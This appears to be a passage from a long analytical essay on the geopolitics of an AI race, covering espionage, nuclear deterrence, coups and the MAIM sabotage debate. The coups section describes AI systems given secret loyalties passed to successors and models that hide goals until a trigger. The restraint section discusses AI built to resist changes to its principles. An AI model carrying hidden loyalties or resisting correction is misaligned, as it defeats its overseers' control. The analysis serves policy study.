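The calculation also assumes that the rival has to make its own advances. If it stole the leader's first fast system after one month, its research would speed up, and the gap would peak at one and a quarter years instead of five. Katzke and Futerman think perfect security is impossible, because staff make mistakes and spies can bribe, blackmail or persuade them. Cutting computers off from the internet and watching staff closely would help, but these measures cost money and put off talented people. They would also concentrate the project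 in a few places, where one attack could destroy it.

Rivals can learn a lot from the leader without stealing anything. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that buys access to a model can also train its own systems on that model's answers. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading public models.

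A lead of a few months is reassuring only while every lab's research runs at about the same speed. A lab six months behind in 2026 could be five years behind soon after the leader automated its research. Outsiders also underestimate the gap because the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

Secrets might also become easier to keep. If AI did nearly all the research, very few people would know anything worth stealing, so a foreign intelligence service would have fewer people to bribe. But the leader would need to run its best systems in many places to profit from them, and each place would be a target. Rendall and colleagues list espionage among the reasons some analysts expect any advantage to be short-lived. This reason is among the hardest to assess because nobody outside the companies and spy agencies knows how much has already been stolen.

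### From better AI to factories and armies

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes how a lead in AI could turn into power. The leader would use its systems to interfere with rivals' AI development and to build an economic, then industrial, and eventually military advantage, perhaps with "wonder weapons" that nobody has yet imagined.

The political scientist James Fearon is among the sceptics who expect delays between a good idea and its use. In the Perry World House collection, he imagines an AI devising a brilliant way to make swarms of drones work together. People would still have to build factories, make many small decisions about production, and work out how soldiers would use the drones. Better analysis doesn't remove the conflicts among these people, who want different things and each know things the others don't.

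Manufacturing also causes delays. Forethought notes that no country can make advanced chips alone, because the steps are spread across the world. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes essential machines for printing circuits onto chips. A leader that lost access to these machines would have to rediscover decades of engineering, and even a superintelligence would have to wait for a new factory to be built.

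If AI improves gradually, a country may not need to build the best AI first. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that a state can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier. Its competitiveness depends on how well it spreads the technology through its economy and armed forces. On this view, the second country to build the best AI could end up stronger than the first if it was quicker to use it everywhere.

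Even a short lead could change borders. Fearon thinks the first army to exploit AI in battle might seize or hold marginal territory, as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He considers this danger serious but familiar, since armies have always gained from new weapons.

Fearon's argument about slow organisations applies mainly while people do the work. An army of robots designed, built and commanded by AI would have far fewer conflicting interests to reconcile. Building one would take years, but a country that did so would have removed the obstacle Fearon relies on most.

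### Getting past nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing on the battlefield. To dominate such a country, the winner would have to take away its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a country could do this by destroying every weapon at once, cutting the networks that carry the order to fire, or building defences good enough to stop the missiles.

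Submarines make the first method very hard. Radar barely works through seawater, the oceans are full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would be a disaster for the attacker.

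AI would be more useful for finding trucks that carry missiles. The United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can read, and a program that picked out likely launchers would shrink the area an attacker had to bomb. But even without advanced AI, Russia and China could put nets over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster.

An attacker would need a near-perfect success rate against each of these targets to be confident of destroying them all. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 submarines, trucks and silos, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of them. To be 95 per cent sure, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per target. These figures treat the attempts as independent, but in practice one flaw in the plan could spoil many of them at once. Nobody could test the plan beforehand, so a president would have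 to rely on the AI's estimates of the success rates.

Attacking the command networks wouldn't be enough either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if Britain is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to damage the command networks, though the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network without risking a war.

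The case for dominance looks strongest in missile defence. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival is too expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI did most of the design, engineering and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI would still pay $1 million for each missile. A leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites to find trucks and submarines, and underwater drones to follow the submarines.

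In this example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Research and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of spending at two rocket companies that Pimpale examined. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects some of it to, because the price of specialised parts is mostly engineering and testing. A much richer country could also afford to spend as much on each interceptor as its rival spends on each missile, but the rival could raise the cost of defence with decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

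Fearon adds that a state that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could patrol large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where foreign navies cannot follow. He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat all these measures. But he argues that if people may imagine any power they like for AI, the only policy that makes sense is destroying all AI research everywhere, since nobody could trust even their own government with such an AI.

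Most of these schemes are also slow and visible. In the earlier calculation, the leader has six months before its rival's research speeds up too, which is very little time to build and launch thousands of satellites, however good the designs are. Winter-Levy worries more about an advance that nobody could see, such as software that suddenly gets much better at reading images a country already has. A rival might not know that its trucks had become easy to find. In his view, the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states adapt.

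How much protection is enough is a political judgement. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think an attacker would gain little by destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker's country. American policymakers have long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, and that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thought that way might act on a much less complete advantage. Patell and Guest report that Coates nevertheless considers a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, even for the only country with powerful AI, because the technical conditions are so demanding.

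Nuclear weapons protect a country's vital interests but not everything it wants. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A dominant AI power could therefore get its way wherever its rivals cared less. A winner that could command every country except the few that have nuclear weapons would fall short of the definition, but the difference would matter little to people in countries without them, such as Brazil or Indonesia.

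### Winning by growth alone

A country might become dominant without threatening anyone, by outgrowing every other country. Davidson argues at Forethought that after AGI a country could turn its output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size, but in this case the larger country would grow faster and pull away.

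Suppose one country has twice the output of another and is growing by 3 per cent a year, while the smaller is growing by 1.5 per cent. If each country's growth rate keeps rising in proportion to its output, the larger will have about 11 times the output of the smaller after 30 years and about 100 times after 33. Soon after that, the formula gives infinite output, so physical limits would have to slow growth at some point. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

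If every country could use the new technology, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the total.

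Davidson finds one objection most convincing: other countries could adopt the leader's technology, as Japan and China did with foreign inventions to grow quickly in the twentieth century. After AGI, American companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might instruct workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would leave those robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

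Davidson also considers how a single company could become dominant. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories and machines than the rest of the world combined. If it started with $1 trillion of these and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, against about $400 trillion for everyone else. But he estimates that just after AGI, such equipment would double about once a year. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, which would give governments plenty of time to intervene. He later added that systems produced by an intelligence explosion might achieve this growth faster.

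A country that won the race would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have had little success in forcing it to do what they want.

### Who would hold the power

So far "the winner" has meant a country, but a few people would probably control its AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace those people would remove this check. A head of state could push for military robots that prioritize the leader's orders, and strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

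The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might instruct the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal only to the executive, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, a government might buy some of those systems for its military. Researchers have built test models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, but nobody has shown that a secret loyalty could survive several generations of training and a military's inspections.

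One person might also gain sole access to the best systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion systems that match human experts, if those systems were as efficient as the brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. With that many experts to plan strategy, write propaganda and break into computers, a small group might need few soldiers to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene.

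All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's, and much of it depends on governments handing their armies over to machines. The danger falls if several companies have similar systems, because they can expose or resist one another. A race increases the danger because it encourages armies to automate quickly and gives governments a reason to merge their companies' projects into one.

Katzke and Futerman add that a hurried, secret project would give voters, courts and legislators no say in what the system was for. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, trusts the constitution's checks and balances to keep the country free afterwards. Katzke and Futerman reply that those checks work only because no part of the government can overpower the others, and that whoever commanded a superintelligence could overpower them all. At best, they suggest, the country might end up with "enlightened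 despotism". They argue that a superintelligence would need principles its own operators could not override, like those of soldiers who refuse illegal orders.

Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties, and that outside experts check for such loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. These safeguards are a small burden compared with the danger, but some of them conflict with keeping a lead. The more people who can inspect a model and use its full capabilities, the more chances a spy has to steal it, so a government that cared only about beating its rival would limit access to a few people, which is the arrangement that makes a coup easiest.

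### Countries that back a winner

Some middle powers might hope to share in a superpower's victory, and Davidson describes how they could contribute. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, and by extending export controls on AI chips they might together outgrow authoritarian countries.

The allies would then have to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or a binding commitment might hold the bloc together. But the United States would be by far its largest member and could decide it no longer needed the others.

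If a country promised in advance how it would use its AI, that would only partly reassure others. Patell and Guest, who study how America could reassure its adversaries, explain that a government's aims can change with its officials and might become more aggressive at the prospect of overwhelming power. The consequences of breaking a promise might also seem trivial to a country that had become extremely rich. Allies would have the same reasons for doubt as adversaries. Such promises are more believable if they limit what the country can do later, but several ways to do that depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

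Middle powers have some bargaining power in the meantime. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, which gives the leader a strong reason to bargain. Middle powers' bargaining power will shrink as the leader learns to make what it now imports, so those that want inspections, a share of the technology or a say in how the winner uses its AI would do best to ask before anyone has won.

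## How fear of losing could start a war

A country that expects to lose the race could bargain with the leader. If it has nuclear weapons or a strong army, it could also launch a preventive attack, striking the leader's AI projects before the leader becomes too powerful to resist. But war is so destructive that the two governments should nearly always be able to find a deal they both prefer, so it isn't obvious why they would fight.

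### The promise a rising power can't make

A rising power can promise to treat its rival well in future, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. The rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Scholars call this the commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon described it in his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, and Robert Powell took it further in 2006. As Patell and Guest point out, Powell showed that it can lead to war even when both sides have complete information, so better spying or franker diplomacy would not remove it.

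In an example with invented numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The laggard is behind in AI but still has a strong army, and it would win a war today with probability p. After the leader's AI breakthrough, the laggard's chance of winning would fall to q. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and each side loses c by fighting.

If the laggard fights now, it can expect 2p − c. If it keeps the peace, the most the leader can offer it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the leader need only offer what the laggard could get by fighting then, which is q − c, or nothing if that is below zero. The laggard therefore attacks if

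2p − c > 1 + max(0, q − c)

| Chance of winning now (p) | Chance later (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of peace, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Peace |

Both sides would do better without the war in the top row. If the laggard received 0.6 in each period, it would get 1.2 in total and the leader would get 0.8, compared with the 1.1 and 0.7 they can expect from war. But in the second period the leader could cut the laggard's share to nothing, and the laggard would be too weak to resist. Even giving the laggard the whole prize in the first period wouldn't make up for that.

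The example also helps explain why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. Suppose the prize lasts for ten periods and the laggard expects to get nothing after the first. With the same low cost of war, it would fight even with a 12 per cent chance of winning, because the alternative is a permanent loss. But if a nuclear war cost as much as eight periods of the prize, the laggard would fight only if its chance of winning was above 90 per cent.

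Doubt about whether the breakthrough will come also weakens the laggard's reason to attack. Suppose that without a breakthrough, the laggard's chance of winning in the second period stays at 0.6, so it can still demand 0.5 of the prize. In the top row of the table, it would then attack only if it was more than 80 per cent sure that the breakthrough was coming. The prospect of a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition lasts, gives a laggard a very strong reason to attack, while nuclear weapons and doubt about AI give it strong reasons to wait.

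### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND (2025), examines how far this reasoning applies to AGI and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes four main variables from the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: the shift in power that a government expects, how well an attack would work, what the government would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks a conflict with its rival is inevitable. A government that expects to fight eventually has less to lose by starting the war itself.

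The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will stay ahead. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs firmly enough to start a war before AGI exists, because they would be acting on a forecast. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

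Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the country that had already won the race. It would know from experience what AGI could do, and its AI might make the attack easier. The United States was in a similar position when it alone had nuclear weapons. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war to stop it from building a bomb, but the United States did not do so.

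Other authors think an attack is much more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, expect great powers to sabotage any rival that is about to gain sole control of superintelligence. They cite Russell's idea and the fact that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid an unfavourable shift in power. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

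Russia may have more reason than China to attack a country that is ahead in AI. China can hope to catch up, but Russia has little AI industry of its own, and its nuclear weapons could already destroy any country. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think a country in Russia's position might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' AI.

Import AI observes that this makes it awkward to warn governments about AI. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may take safety more seriously, but by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning they are also more likely to attack.

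### Attacks on weapons programmes

Governments have bombed the nuclear programmes of countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Governments have been more cautious with stronger countries. American officials decided against attacking China's programme, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969 but did not.

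The strikes have a mixed record. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq spent the 1980s on a larger, secret programme. A strike that only delays a rival can still be worthwhile if the attacker uses the time well. In a race to AGI, a laggard might use a two-year delay to catch up, and then have much less reason to fear the leader.

These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. A reactor is one building with one purpose, and a government that bombs it can say exactly what it wanted to prevent. AI companies run their research in many places, on the same kinds of computers that serve their customers. On the other hand, no country that bombed a reactor thought it was about to lose its independence permanently. If a government believed it was about to lose its independence to a rival with advanced AI, its past caution would be a poor guide to what it would do.

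### Taiwan

An AI race could most easily turn into a war over Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States arms it, and American AI companies depend on its chip factories. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the race could slow down American companies by blockading or invading Taiwan, without attacking the United States itself. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

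But a blockade would only stop new chips from arriving. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, and the United States has far more of them than China does. A blockade would therefore do the most damage if it came years before the expected breakthrough, and very little if it came in the last months. Since China would gain most by acting early, when it had the least evidence that it was losing, it is less likely to attack Taiwan for the sake of AI alone. AI would more plausibly add to the reasons China already has.

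The United States tries to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan through strategic ambiguity, neither promising to defend the island nor ruling it out. If deterrence failed, the war could spread to AI infrastructure. Oscar Delaney writes in his review of AI deterrence for IAPS that Chinese attacks on US data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.

### Deterrence by sabotage

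Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to create stability, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was complete. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rival states already have the motive and the means to disrupt each other's AI projects. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years.

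The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, in which each step is more drastic than the one before:

1. Covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
3. Physical attacks on data centres.
4. Wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains that the ladder gives the other side a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. The institute wants to stop the development of AI smarter than people, so Abecassis is sympathetic to the goal.

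Delaney imagines that China might hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at power lines and data centres. The most extreme step would be to explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, where the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

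To keep MAIM working, rivals would also have to tell one another which projects they would attack, allow some inspection of their data centres, and avoid protecting those centres so well that sabotage became impossible. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But MAD deters countries from attacking, while MAIM relies on their readiness to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They don't expect it to last as long as MAD has, but hope it will hold for some years, until countries can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

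### Knowing when to strike

AI improves a little at a time, without a signal as unmistakable as a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that a leader could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a clear enough line, and that rivals should act if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation of AI without human help.

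Abecassis doubts that anyone could watch for that moment from abroad. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. Even they can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it a great deal after the main training. OpenAI's record in 2026 supports this objection, since its agents took over a growing share of research tasks without any clear moment when AI research became automatic. Several American companies are automating their research at once, and a foreign government would have to judge how far along each one was.

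Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't said how devastating the attack would have to be, and no one has tested the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably send more if it knew that no NATO country would shoot them down. Low-level sabotage would also show the other side what a state won't tolerate.

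This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM needs a precise line, but staying well away from a vague line is harder with AI than in the examples. A country can leave another's power grid alone without giving up anything it does every day, but to keep its AI research well short of a vague line, it would have to hold back an industry in which its companies have invested enormous sums.

Abecassis also worries that the final stage could take only days or weeks, too short a time for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are wrong, they would want to draw the line earlier, which would require much better information about what rivals are doing. They hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it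 needs the inspections to detect.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks this uncertainty makes MAIM dangerous as well as ineffective. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The fear would indeed exist without MAIM, but a policy of having generals prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, and treating such attacks as legitimate, makes it easier to act on a mistake.

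### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr argues that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might also do less than their planners hoped. Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies as they go, so they could return to an earlier copy if they noticed interference. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A similar worm aimed at AI companies would have to work on several kinds of chip in many places, and the companies could turn off the power when they discovered it.

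But an attacker may not have to destroy much. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the US military afraid to use them. A defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that stealing a model would serve the same purpose as sabotage because it would narrow the gap between the two countries.

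A more basic objection is that the threat of sabotage may not give a racing state a reason to stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) note that a country that halts its project gives up roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. It may as well keep going, since there is some chance the sabotage will fail. Suppose success is worth 100, and both stopping and being sabotaged are worth 0. Continuing with a 10 per cent chance of success is then worth 10 on average. The threat deters only if being sabotaged leaves the country worse off than stopping, in this example by more than about 11.

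Attackers could create such a loss by threatening targets other than AI, such as ports, power stations or military bases. Strategists would call this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. Abecassis thinks MAIM could not work without such threats, but that they would make a wider war much more likely.

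Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as letting AI design its successors without supervision. If it rejected inspections and kept going through repeated sabotage, its rivals would at least be sure of its intentions and could justify "sober next steps", which presumably include force. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but slowing a rival is much less than the deterrence that the name MAIM suggests.

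A country considering sabotage must also fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same American threat to argue that vague threats work. If they are right, the threat would also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

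Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM comes about in practice. The same figures give about a 17 per cent chance of the more dangerous outcome, in which China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and the steps depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

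### Surviving an attack instead

Some researchers at RAND would prefer each country to make its AI industry hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call this approach *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, after a Cold War term for surviving a nuclear attack before responding to it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produced. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep the government's options open. It isn't a plan to win the race, and it doesn't slow the race down.

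Under a similar plan from Mazarr, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and spread out, hide and protect its data centres. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, so AI strategists should try to make sabotage pointless.

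The two approaches give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to remain vulnerable, and would treat heavy protection as a sign that a country was preparing to seize power. Mazarr wants them well protected, so that nobody is tempted to attack. The approaches also conflict on computer security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should not want security good enough to keep out the best state hackers, because rivals need to be able to see what is happening and interfere. But security that weak would also let a thief take a powerful model and run it without safeguards.

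Who is right depends largely on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and to take years to turn into military power. There would be no single moment when one side gained total dominance or the other had a clear reason to attack. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts mostly seem to see the competition this way. If AI does develop this way, protecting data centres looks like the safer choice.

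If progress is sudden, protecting data centres would help keep the leader safe from attack until it finished, which a frightened laggard would want to prevent. Faster progress at OpenAI since early 2026 makes sudden progress harder to dismiss, though AI could still take years to change the balance of military power. Mazarr's plan would also do little to reassure a country that has already fallen far behind, because surviving an attack on its data centres wouldn't protect it from a rival with much better weapons.

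### How a leader could bind itself

A leader could also address the fear directly by convincing its rivals that it would not use its power to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this restraint. The rivals fear what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. They think the United States should consider restraint out of self-interest, since a war with a nearly equal power would be terrible even if the United States won. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

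Rivals would have the same doubts about such a promise as allies would. Patell and Guest call these doubts the power shift problem (a dominant country may shrug off any penalty for breaking its word) and the type shift problem (its officials and their aims may change). The power shift problem undermines each of the usual ways in which countries show good faith:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Weakness |
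|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks its word | A dominant country may not mind losing its reputation, and its voters may not punish it |
| Sunk costs, such as giving up something valuable now | Immediately, whatever it does later | An aggressive country would also pay, to avoid an attack until it was dominant |
| Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of an arrangement | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive country would also agree to pay |
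| Reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow | Immediately, with a refund if it keeps its word | The assets would have to be worth more to it than dominance |

Signals that require the same sacrifice whether or not a country keeps its promise are especially weak. They normally work because only a sincere country is willing to make the sacrifice. But an aggressive country has more to gain from reaching dominance than a peaceful one, so it has even more reason to make the sacrifice to avoid being attacked early. Escrow is more promising, although no country has tried it on anything like this scale.

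The leader could instead make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that can't design superweapons, or that refuses to help attack other countries even when its own government orders it to. But users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to be sure the leader had no secret system without these restrictions, and even harmless scientific AI could lead to new weapons.

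A guarantee built into an AI would also have to apply to its successors, since the AI might help build one without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to work on a successor unless the successor is bound in the same way. But this would mean building AI that resists changes to its principles, and engineers need to be able to change a system's goals if they turn out to be wrong. The proposal could therefore make an AI takeover more likely, even if it made war less likely.

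Restraint looks more practical if it doesn't have to be perfect. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one against them. They may also expect to catch up later, so a promise of restraint would have to hold for only a few years. In the worked example, the laggard attacks because it expects to get nothing in the second period. It would keep the peace if it expected more than 0.1 of the prize, which would be the case if it saw a better than one in five chance that the leader would then share the prize equally.

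For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend several modest measures together. Regular diplomacy would give rivals up-to-date evidence of American aims as officials changed. American companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Users might still find ways around such a rule, but it would show what the company and the government intended. A legal process for changing the rule would make it harder to remove quietly.

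Washington can't leave it to AI companies alone to calm rivals' fears, because rivals may not distinguish between the companies and the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. They may see any American company that gets far enough ahead the same way, whatever the US government has promised.

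## How a close contest could slip out of everyone's control

A close contest could end badly even if no country gained a decisive lead and none chose to attack. Closely matched rivals have strong reasons to let machines make more of their decisions, since machines are faster and cheaper than people. In a military crisis, leaders might then have too little time to stop a war none of them wanted. In peacetime, people might gradually lose their influence over companies and governments that no longer needed them.

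### Crises at machine speed

An army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't, and software can break into a network before anyone has read the first warning. In April 2026, Ukrainian officials announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to ground robots and aerial drones in an assault without Ukrainian infantry, according to *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, an article from the African Futures and Innovation programme at South Africa's Institute for Security Studies. People still supervise such weapons, but if one side loosens that supervision to gain speed, the other has a reason to do the same.

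The danger grows when two automated systems react to each other, and their speed is most dangerous if they overreact. Suppose each side answers every hostile move with one that is 10 per cent stronger. After 24 moves, they are about ten times as strong. If governments make one move a day, this takes more than three weeks, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. If automated systems make one move a minute, it takes 24 minutes. But if each response is 10 per cent weaker than the last move, the conflict dies down, and faster systems only end it sooner.

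Strategists call the worst case a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped make American share prices plunge and rebound within about half an hour. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war between two great powers.

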